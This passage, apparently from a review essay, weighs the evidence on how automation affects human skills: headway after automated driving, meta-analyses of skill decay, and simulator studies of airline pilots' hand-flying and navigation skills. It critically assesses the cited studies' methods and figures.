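The overall fall in headway is weak evidence that automation changed behaviour, because Louw and colleagues had no group that drove by hand throughout and the baseline drive always came first. They note that drivers usually keep a headway of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, so the initial 3.78 seconds may partly reflect caution in an unfamiliar simulator. The difference in headway between the two automated conditions is better evidence, because the researchers balanced the order of the conditions. That difference was 0.35 seconds, or about 6 metres at the road's 40-mile-per-hour limit.

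Such effects may be perceptual. After a long time very close to another car, an ordinary gap may look larger. Another possible explanation is that drivers learn that close following has had no bad consequences and become willing to take more risk. If the perceptual explanation is right, the effect should be larger in people who watched the road than in those who did something else. Louw and colleagues gave one group a visual task on a touchscreen during automation and left the other free to look around, and the two groups reduced their headway by similar amounts. This counts somewhat against the perceptual explanation, although the group with the task may have glanced up, and everyone could see the car ahead during the takeover.

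Some drivers may also have kept roughly the gap they had at takeover. Headway fell by 1.23 seconds when there was already a car in front at takeover, and by 0.92 seconds when drivers had to catch up with a new one. Keeping the existing gap cannot explain the whole effect, because drivers also followed more closely than at first when they had to choose a new gap.

Louw and colleagues conclude that drivers were unaware that their own headway had shrunk, but their evidence for this is mixed. Participants noticed the short automated gap, and 84% disagreed that it was safe. Afterwards, 92% said they had not kept the same distance themselves, and they were right, since their own headway averaged about 2.5 seconds, five times the automated one. However, a driver can correctly reject the automated gap without noticing that their own has shrunk.

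To test awareness more directly, Louw and colleagues compared drivers' headway with how strongly they agreed that automation had changed their driving. The correlation was about zero after the short gap, which suggests that drivers could not tell how much they had changed. It was −0.34 after the long gap, which the researchers interpret as drivers believing the opposite of what they had done. But if this correlation is between agreement and headway itself, drivers who reported a change tended to follow more closely, which would indicate some awareness. The researchers also did not ask drivers whether they were following more or less closely.

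Drivers notice and correct poor steering as they drive, but a shorter headway causes no problem until the car ahead brakes. The German participants still returned to longer gaps without anything going wrong, perhaps because following closely felt uncomfortable. Each experiment lasted a single session, so neither can show whether the change would last longer after months of automated driving.

### Smaller effects on a test track

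Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, used a real car on a Swedish test track and found much milder changes. Their 17 participants, all Volvo employees, played a game on a tablet while the car appeared to drive itself, though a person was actually driving from the back seat. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, an alarm signalled them to take over. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing traffic cones laid out like roadworks, which the participants had to steer through.

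| Average across drivers | Manual driving | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 17.96 m/s | 18.92 m/s | 18.90 m/s |
| Highest forward acceleration | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering at least as early as in manual driving. Their highest accelerations were 15% to 38% higher than in manual driving, whereas Pipkorn and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which they were 1.7 to 3 times as high. Even the higher sideways accelerations were well below the roughly 4 metres per second squared that marks an evasive manoeuvre.

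Part of the difference may arise because drivers in a real car feel its motion and the resistance of its controls, which simulators reproduce imperfectly or not at all. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment on German motorways in which drivers stabilised their driving within five seconds of taking over, but those drivers faced no hazard.

Warning time is a more convincing explanation. In the simulator experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues used for comparison, the alarm sounded just as the hazard appeared, so drivers had to find the controls and avoid the hazard at the same time. On the test track, the alarm sounded five to seven seconds before the cones came into view. When the cones appeared, all but three drivers already had their hands on the wheel and had switched the automation off, and those three were late only after the longer automated drive. Some of the aftereffect measured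 in simulators may therefore just be the time drivers take to get ready.

Practice may also have hidden an aftereffect, because the drivers had already steered through the cones twice and the manual comparison run always came before the automated ones. The drivers were Volvo employees, so it is less certain that other drivers would do as well, but this does not explain why they steered earlier after automation than in their own manual driving.

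The small increases in speed and acceleration may not be calibration errors either. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the car slowed while drivers were finding the pedals, and that drivers then sped up to catch the vehicle ahead. They propose separating these explanations by running the same procedure in a simulator and on a track, with enough warning for drivers to be ready before the hazard appears.

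The track results do not contradict the findings on steering ratio or headway. The car's steering did not change during automation, so drivers did not have to learn a new steering response. The automation also kept a comfortable 2.5-second gap, and the researchers measured how drivers steered through the cones but did not measure how closely they followed afterwards.

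## How fast do unused skills fade, and do mental skills fade faster?

The drivers in those experiments had steered by hand only minutes earlier, but skill decay usually concerns much longer gaps. An army may call up reservists months after their last exercise, and a doctor who learned to insert a breathing tube during training may in the next five years treat only two patients who need one. Studies of such gaps most directly test Bainbridge's claim that disuse can turn an expert back into something like a beginner.

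### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers train people on a task, test them, keep them away from it for a set period, and test them again. To compare tasks as different as typing and tank gunnery, they express the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average:

d = (average score at retest − average score at end of training) ÷ standard deviation

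Suppose trainees average 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 73 points six months later. Then d is −0.7, a loss of 0.7 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, losing one full standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the newly trained group to its 16th percentile.

The effect size d measures a loss relative to the spread of scores between people, so it does not show whether someone's work is still good enough. If the trainees' scores had a standard deviation of 5, the same seven-point drop would be a loss of 1.4 standard deviations.

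A retest can also understate how much skill people have lost, because it gives them practice. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt by more than two feet and then leaves the other nine within six inches of the hole. The average of all ten putts would suggest the golfer had forgotten very little. Tatel therefore used only the first attempt wherever a study reported it separately, but many studies did not.

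Even so, people did better after the break than before it in 378 of Tatel's 1,352 before-and-after comparisons. In 256 of those, the break lasted a week or less, so the retest may have continued the training. Relearning during the retest or unreported practice could explain some of the 122 improvements after longer breaks. Testing people after one month also gives them some practice before a six-month test, so a cleaner design would use a separate group for each interval.

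Relearning is usually quicker than first learning, as experimenters who used themselves as subjects found over a century ago. One of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another researcher tested his own typing 25 years after learning and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. People in these early studies typically could not match their old performance at first, but they needed less time to recover it than they had needed to reach it. Psychologists call the difference savings:

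savings = 1 − (practice needed to relearn ÷ practice needed to learn)

Someone who took 20 hours to learn a task and needs five to relearn it has savings of 75%, however bad their first attempt after the break was. Part of the skill must have survived without showing in that attempt. This fits the theory that people forget skills because other learning interferes with retrieval, since practice would then restore access to a memory that still exists. It also fits the rival theory that memories weaken with time, if they weaken only partly.

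In an emergency, how well an overseer performs on the first attempt matters more than how quickly they can relearn the skill. A returning cyclist can wobble for a minute without much harm, but Tatel points out that a person giving heart massage has to do it well immediately, because the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

### Losses by length of disuse

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. The analysis excluded 11 extreme results, leaving 178.

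| Time without practice | Data points | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues conclude that loss grows with disuse, and their abstract reports a loss of 0.01 immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year. But loss does not rise steadily in the detailed results, where people away from a task for one to three months had lost less than people away for a week. Skills don't recover by themselves, so this is probably because the studies and tasks differ from one time period to the next. Half of all the data points come from breaks of one to seven days, and the figure for more than a year is based on three data points.

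The article also misstates its own result when it says that after a year the average participant was performing at "less than 92%" of their earlier level. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means the average participant scored lower than about 92% of the people who had just finished training. Their own score could have dropped by a tenth or by half, depending on how widely the scores were spread.

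*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) used far more data, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimated how much the loss grows with each month of disuse, rather than sorting the breaks into categories. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06.

Multiplying these slopes by the number of months understates the total loss, because the fitted lines start above zero. In Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, the line for accuracy starts at a loss of 0.25 and the line for speed at 0.14. None of the studies retested people within a day, so these starting values may reflect a quick early loss or people being out of rhythm on their first attempt.

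| Months without practice | Accuracy: slope alone | Accuracy: full prediction | Speed: slope alone | Speed: full prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

After a year, a person who was average at the end of training would be less accurate than almost nine in ten newly trained people.

Tatel and Ackerman also report that people lost half of what training had gained them after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. The dissertation's figures show where these times come from. Training improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations, half of which is 0.745, and speed by 1.89, half of which is 0.945. Subtracting the starting loss and dividing by the monthly slope gives:

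accuracy: (0.745 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 6 months

speed: (0.945 − 0.14) ÷ 0.06 ≈ 13 months

Accuracy and speed fade at similar monthly rates, and the margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that accuracy fades twice as fast. Speed takes longer to halve mostly because training had improved it more and less of it was lost at the start. Even if speed faded at the same monthly rate as accuracy, it would still take about ten months to halve.

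These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. The length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% in speed results. The evidence is also thin for long breaks, where employers most need it. Of the 493 breaks in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week, and only 14 were longer than a year.

### Mental and physical tasks

Arthur and colleagues divided tasks into physical ones, which need strength, endurance or coordination, and cognitive ones, which involve perception, mental operations, problem solving and decisions. People lost 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. In a 2013 meta-analysis of workplace training by Wang and colleagues, which Tatel summarises, people lost 0.35 on mainly cognitive tasks and gained 0.23 on mainly physical ones. The gain suggests that some of those retests measured further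 learning.

Tatel and Ackerman's review cannot show whether mental skills fade faster than physical ones, because it covers only skills with a motor component. It excludes reciting the steps of a procedure and answering multiple-choice questions. Many of the skills it covers, such as surgical procedures, are partly mental, but it includes no purely mental skills for comparison.

Tatel applied Arthur and colleagues' method to studies from the same period, up to 1998, but kept only motor skills. After a week or less, accuracy had fallen by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 for Arthur and colleagues' mixture of tasks. This suggests that non-motor tasks, some of which involved memorising nonsense syllables, caused much of the early loss in the original analysis. But after more than a year, accuracy on motor tasks had fallen by 2.51 standard deviations, about twice the original analysis's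 1.27. Both long-term figures come from very few data points, seven and three, and the two analyses used partly different studies. These results don't support the idea that physical skills are safe indefinitely.

Arthur and colleagues' gap of 0.40 is also hard to interpret because their physical and cognitive tasks differed in other ways.

| | Physical tasks | Cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 69 | 109 |
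| Average loss | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Artificial laboratory tasks | 28 (41%) | 83 (76%) |
| Scored on accuracy rather than speed | 50 (72%) | 95 (87%) |
| Continuous rather than step by step | 35 (51%) | 85 (78%) |

By a rough calculation, scoring could account for a quarter of the gap Arthur and colleagues found between physical and cognitive tasks. Across all tasks, people lost 1.00 standard deviations when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. If only scoring affected the results, the mix of accuracy and speed scores in the table would produce a loss of 0.81 for physical tasks and 0.91 for cognitive ones, a gap of 0.10.

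The large share of artificial tasks may make skills seem to fade faster than they do in real work. In Tatel's dataset, accuracy fell 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks. The gap was small in the smaller 1998 dataset, where people lost only 0.05 more on artificial tasks than on natural ones. People may care more about keeping a skill they expect to use. Real tasks also tend to be more complex, and Tatel's results linked complexity to slower loss.

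Arthur and colleagues averaged over breaks of every length when they compared the two kinds of task. If the cognitive studies happened to use longer breaks, that alone would make the cognitive loss look larger. The result therefore shows that people had lost more on cognitive tasks by the time researchers tested them, but not that cognitive skills fade faster.

### Why physical skills might last longer

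One explanation is that people have practised them more. Overlearning is practice beyond the point at which a person first performs a task correctly. A cyclist repeats the skill thousands of times after that point, whereas a trainee who recites an emergency procedure correctly once may never go through it again. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 83% of their data points lacked information about overlearning, so they would have struggled to detect one.

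If overlearning is the reason, mental skills that people practise as much should last just as well. Most adults' mental arithmetic is probably an example. But the benefit of extra practice can fade. In one experiment, 465 students practised keeping a moving pointer on target for either one hour or eight. The eight-hour group did better at first, but two years later the groups performed equally well.

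Physical skills may also last because many physical tasks are continuous. A driver keeping a car in its lane makes constant small corrections, while a pilot running a preflight check must remember separate steps in a fixed order. People repeat the movements of a continuous task many times a minute, so they overlearn it without intending to. They can also see what movement is needed next, whereas a pilot who forgets a step may find nothing on the instrument panel to remind them of it.

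Early research supported this explanation. *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a 1972 review for NASA by Gardlin and Sitterley, reports that a 1961 survey by Naylor and Briggs found continuous skills better retained. But Naylor and Briggs warned that none of the experiments had measured whether the two kinds of task were equally difficult or equally well organised. Later experiments varied how predictable a task's sequence was, and the results led Gardlin and Sitterley to reject the division into two kinds of task. In their view, a list of steps is hard to retain when it has no pattern, and a tracking task is easier because one movement leads into the next.

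The meta-analyses disagree about how well continuous tasks are retained. Arthur and colleagues found greater losses on them (1.04, against 0.71 for step-by-step tasks), and suggest this is because so many of their continuous tasks were cognitive. Wang and colleagues found smaller losses on continuous tasks. Tatel found no difference in accuracy, but continuous tasks were retained better when the score combined speed and accuracy. People also have more chance to relearn continuous tasks during the retest, which would make those tasks look better retained than they are.

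Some of the apparent difference may come from how researchers measure performance. Leaving out one step of a ten-step procedure is an obvious error, while a pilot who holds altitude slightly less steadily than before may still be within the limits. Accuracy scores can also make training look complete too early. People often stop making errors long before they stop getting faster, so training that ends after one perfect run may leave the skill fragile.

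Speed and accuracy can also trade off. Someone returning to a task may work slowly to avoid mistakes, and would then appear to have lost speed but no accuracy. Tatel found that in studies reporting both measures, the two losses correlated at only 0.16, so the loss in one is a poor guide to the loss in the other. This matters for overseers because they often cannot choose to slow down.

### Both kinds of skill in one job

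Comparing two skills within the same job removes several of these problems, because the same people learn both and then leave both unused for the same length of time. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer made such a comparison in a 1971 study of flying by instruments without a view outside. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), they trained people to proficiency, had them stop flying altogether, and tested them four months later. Gardlin and Sitterley, who cite a 1960 report of the work, add that the study used a Link Trainer, a ground-based flight simulator.

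People retained the hand-eye skills of scanning the instruments and moving the controls surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. According to an account by the Flight Safety Foundation, these cognitive skills were recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

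This is better evidence than Arthur and colleagues' averages, since differences in the people or in the length of the break cannot explain it. It still does not show that the skills faded because they were mental, because the study also compares a continuous task, moving the controls, with a step-by-step one, following a procedure. Overlearning could also explain the difference, since the result depends on people having learned the hand-eye skills well. A better test would include a continuous mental task, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, and a physical task made of separate steps, such as setting switches in a fixed order, and give people equal practice at each. A single retest at four months also cannot show how fast either kind of skill faded before or after that point.

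US regulators nevertheless used the research to guide their rules on recent flying experience, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual rules, as long as they carry no passengers. For instrument flight, which demands more mental work, the limit is six months. The rule is sensible whichever explanation is right, because a pilot who has forgotten a procedure is in danger.

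### People who watch instead of stopping

None of this research closely matches the situation of overseers, who stay at work but watch a machine do the task, sometimes for years. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed a task during the break, because they regarded rehearsal as practice. Tatel excluded studies in which people had learned only by observing. Neither analysis can therefore show whether watching preserves a skill.

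Some evidence suggests that mental rehearsal could help people retain unused skills. Gardlin and Sitterley report that people retained movement skills better if they imagined performing them during the break, although physical practice worked better still. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1994 meta-analysis in which mental practice helped more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. They reason that people who rehearse might even retain cognitive skills better than physical ones, and that physical skills should last longer only in people who don't rehearse.

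But an overseer can watch without rehearsing anything. A plant operator who decides what to do about a rising temperature before looking at what the controller has done is practising that decision, while one who only checks that no alarm is sounding is not. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment suggests that people easily slip into only checking. Overseers also learn new routines for running the automatic system, and if forgetting comes from interference, those routines could make the old manual ones harder to recall.

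Most overseers do some of the work themselves from time to time, which should slow the loss. In Tatel's data, the monthly decline in accuracy was 0.06 standard deviations smaller when people had occasional chances to perform the task during the break, though there was no clear effect on speed. An earlier retest counted as such a chance, so even one attempt may help.

Skill loss also depends on experience. People in these studies had often learned the skill only recently, and few people learn to perform a skill automatically during training. A controller who worked manually for ten years before automation has overlearned the job far more thoroughly, so the monthly rates probably overstate that person's loss. Bainbridge worried about a later generation who learn the manual task briefly in training and then go straight to monitoring, and the rates may be more accurate for them.

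Takeovers also tend to happen in unfamiliar conditions. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 standard deviations when the retest was in the same setting as the training, and 2.07 when the setting or procedure had changed. The second figure comes from only four data points, but the gap between the two was the largest difference between conditions in their analysis. An overseer who trained on a healthy system and has to take over a failing one faces this kind of change in addition to any loss from disuse.

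Experienced overseers should keep their mental skills but become clumsy with the controls if watching works as mental rehearsal. If watching is mostly passive, their mental skills should fade first, as they did in the instrument-flying study. Testing airline pilots can show which happens, because they spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot.

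## Which flying skills do pilots lose under cockpit automation?

Each automatic system in an airliner takes over a different part of the pilot's work, so pilots can lose practice at one skill while still using another every day.

| System | What it does | What the pilot no longer practises |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and autothrottle | Move the flight controls and set engine thrust | Handling the controls |
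| Flight director | Works out which control movements are needed and displays them as commands | Scanning the instruments and deciding what to correct |
| Flight management computer | Calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks position and starts each new leg of the route | Keeping track of position and working out what comes next |
| Crew alerting system | Monitors equipment, identifies failures and often recommends a remedy | Noticing odd readings and finding their cause |

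A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the flight director on practises only moving the controls to follow the flight director's commands. To also practise scanning the instruments and deciding how to move the controls, the pilot has to turn off both and fly on "raw data", the plain instrument readings.

Airline procedures also let crews practise mental skills while the automation is on. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew should roughly estimate the point themselves, and when it turns the aircraft onto a new course, they should check the chart.

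### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues tested how well pilots had kept these skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The 16 participants were working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged 17,844 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each pilot spent about five hours on the experiment, mostly in a simulator. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request, but never pointed out a mistake.

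All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying and in navigating by radio beacons, the method the computer replaced. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two turned everything off that often. None ever practised navigating by beacons without the computer.

To test hand flying, the researchers counted an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale. The table shows the total number of errors in each phase of flight. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away from the runway.

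| Phase of flight | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | not tested | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Most errors in the missed approach involved speed. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments on raw data, compared with two of 32 with the flight director. (The article's text reverses this comparison, but its table gives these counts.) During the arrival, pilots did no better with the flight director than without it. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots misunderstood how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off, which would be a gap in knowledge of the automation rather than in handling.

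Casner and his colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills survive reasonably well if pilots once learned them thoroughly. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared these skills to tying shoes or riding a bike.

Pilots had more trouble navigating without the computer.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon and set the course to it | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
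| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment. Their mistakes came from not rechecking the chart, not working out their position, or not preparing for the next step. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. All but one pilot made at least one of these errors.

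Finally, the researchers secretly switched off the alerting system's warnings and caused three instrument failures. In two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong while others in the cockpit still worked. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Failure | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
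| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all of these experienced pilots noticed that something was wrong, but this did not always prevent stall warnings. With the false airspeed, a fault much like the one on Air France flight 447, half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice and the other half four to 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

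### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated 6.9% of the time when flying on raw data, 11.7% with the flight director and 20.0% with the autopilot. They did so 20% of the time when navigating with the computer and 5% when navigating without it.

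The same pilots flew with different levels of automation, so the study is fairly good evidence that automation lets the mind wander. The evidence that wandering thoughts erode skills is weaker. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Unrelated thoughts did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors.

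Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. Momentary distraction, which can cause errors without any loss of skill, probably does not explain most of the navigation errors, because pilots' minds rarely wandered when the computer was off. The pilots whose minds wandered while it was on may always have been weaker navigators.

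### Had the pilots lost these skills?

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The pilots remembered being trained thoroughly, which makes it less likely that they had never learned the skills, but someone can complete a course and still navigate badly.

The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every day, and such pilots might have made mistakes too at an unfamiliar airport with an unhelpful copilot. Pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the other pilots. If lack of practice were the problem, we would expect them to have done better. However, the researchers point out that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, and a comparison of seven pilots with nine could easily miss a benefit.

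The contrast between hand and mental skills is also less sharp than the article's conclusion suggests. Pilots made errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%) and 34 of 336 raw-data hand-flying tasks (10%). Four of the navigation errors followed from earlier ones, because the pilots who set the wrong approach course then missed the point for abandoning the landing. In the missed approach, the hand-flying error rate was higher than the overall navigation error rate. The tasks differed in difficulty, so these rates can't show which skill had faded more.

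Later writers have drawn firmer conclusions than the experiment supports. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as part of the best-established template for how automation affects skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, says Casner and his co-author Jonathan Schooler found that 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks after prolonged autopilot use. In the 747 experiment, 38% is the share of pilots who flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. The paper also uses the figure to derive a forgetting rate of 0.002 a month, but a rate can't be calculated from a single test with no earlier scores.

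### Recent practice and hand flying

Larger studies suggest that hand-flying skills also suffer without practice. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline for *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), and published the work with three colleagues as a journal article in 2010. The pilots flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then had to abandon the landing. In the previous month, they had flown an average of only three approaches largely by hand, out of 25 flights.

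An examiner rated 22% of the flights as merely "tolerable", meaning not necessarily dangerous but not an example for others to follow. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed. The result is more worrying because all the pilots had just passed their annual licence check, which had screened out anyone clearly unsafe.

Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept their airspeed steadier. The correlation between practice and variation in speed was −0.44, after allowing for total flying hours. Total hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance.

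A large aircraft responds slowly, so a pilot can work the controls roughly without much effect on its path. Ebbatson therefore also measured how vigorously the pilots moved the controls, since skilled pilots make smaller corrections. Here the advantage of recent practice over long experience is less clear than the thesis suggests. Across all measures, 12 correlations with recent practice were significant, compared with six for career hours on less automated aircraft. But the reported probabilities imply that Ebbatson used a one-sided test for recent practice, which makes significance easier to reach, and a two-sided test for career hours. With a two-sided test for both, recent practice would have five significant correlations and career hours six. The evidence favouring recent practice therefore comes mainly from airspeed control, which was clearly linked to recent practice but not to career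 hours. Airspeed is important because poor control of it contributes to many accidents involving manual flying.

Even so, a correlation cannot show that practice caused the steadier flying. In interviews for the thesis, pilots said that turning off the automation risks straying outside the limits, while leaving it on lets their skills fade. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) similarly describes a vicious circle in which pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so rely more on automation. If this is right, too little practice makes pilots worse at flying by hand, which is in turn part of the reason they practise too little.

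Long-haul pilots help avoid this problem because their schedules give them few landings whether or not they like flying by hand. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline scheduled nearly all of them to take part, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. After the autopilot failed, the pilots had to use raw data to follow the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway.

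| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Broke the licensing limits | 7 of 27 (26%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

The captains had over four times as much flying experience as the first officers but were almost four times as likely to exceed the limits. They were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. Any of these differences could have contributed.

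In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann separated rank from type of flying by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. The type of fleet predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor than total experience or time since flight school. The captains' age is therefore much less likely to explain the earlier result, although long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than how often they land.

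A 2008 study by Gillen also suggests that pilots' hand-flying skills may decline. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data, including a takeoff and an engine failure, without a briefing. Haslbeck and colleagues report that the pilots performed below certification standards.

### Testing the loss of mental skills

None of these studies followed the same pilots as they lost practice. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, did so for flight planning, which includes calculating times, distances and fuel. Volz and her thesis supervisor, Michael Dorneich, published the research in 2020 as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*.

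Volz first interviewed pilots and watched them plan flights, and identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade. In the experiment that followed, participants were randomly assigned to three groups and completed five planning sessions. All began manually with a flight computer, a hand-held device that works like a slide rule. One group then continued manually, another used a tablet program, and the third alternated between the two.

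After nine weeks, calculation and estimation skills had deteriorated, and using the tablet was not enough to maintain them. People who had stopped working manually took longer and found the task more demanding when they returned to it.

This experiment is better evidence of actual loss than the 747 experiment because it had a first session to compare against and a group that kept practising. It also suggests that people do not keep a mental skill just by using a tool that does the work for them. But nine weeks of planning exercises is very different from 20 years in an airline cockpit, and participants may have spent some of the extra time remembering how to use the slide rule. The experiment also had no hand-flying task, so it cannot show whether hand-flying or mental skills fade faster.

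*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows why comparison groups matter. It tested 24 airline-qualified pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Eleven of the 16 who had been away were tested again five months later.

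Pilots seemed more likely to get worse at gathering information, combining it and making estimates than at planning, predicting and communicating. They also appeared to forget how the flight management computer and autopilot work together, so supervising automation is itself a skill that needs practice.

But half of all the pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, the circuit an aircraft flies while it waits, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. If the researchers had tested only the pilots who had stopped flying, they might easily have blamed the break. The navigation errors in the 747 experiment could have a similar explanation. However, the groups were small and these pilots had stopped flying altogether, so the study provides little evidence about pilots who continue to supervise the automation.

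### How the findings fit together

The studies by Casner, Ebbatson, Haslbeck and Hoermann, and Volz and Dorneich all suggest that people need to practise the particular skill they may have to use, and that thousands of hours in an automated cockpit are a poor substitute. The studies disagree about hand flying. Casner and colleagues found it largely intact, while the two other studies that tested it found it vulnerable.

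Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers tested performance. Casner and colleagues ignored any speed error of less than 10 knots, while Ebbatson measured how much the speed varied and made the flight harder by shutting down an engine. In Casner's experiment, many pilots flying on raw data failed to hold their speed during the missed approach, when the workload rose. Hand-flying skills therefore seem to last well enough for straightforward flying, but pilots who rarely use them seem to cope less well when the flying gets difficult.

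Mental skills plausibly fade faster under automation, but none of the four studies establishes this. Researchers would need to test the same pilots on both kinds of skill before and after years of supervising automation, and compare them with pilots who regularly practised without it. The best support so far comes from the older instrument-flying experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, but its participants had stopped flying completely.

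Work from 2025 and 2026 has not filled this gap. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025) offers a training programme and mathematical models of skill loss, but no new experiment on pilots. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* estimates that half of the skill loss occurs within 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. Those figures come from the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, so they are not estimates for pilots.

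Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports two observations from Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant. He described an analysis of one airline in which 25% to 30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. He also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. Both observations suggest that hand-flying skills may be weaker than Casner and colleagues concluded, though neither comes with earlier figures for the same pilots.

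## Do doctors detect less disease once AI is switched off?

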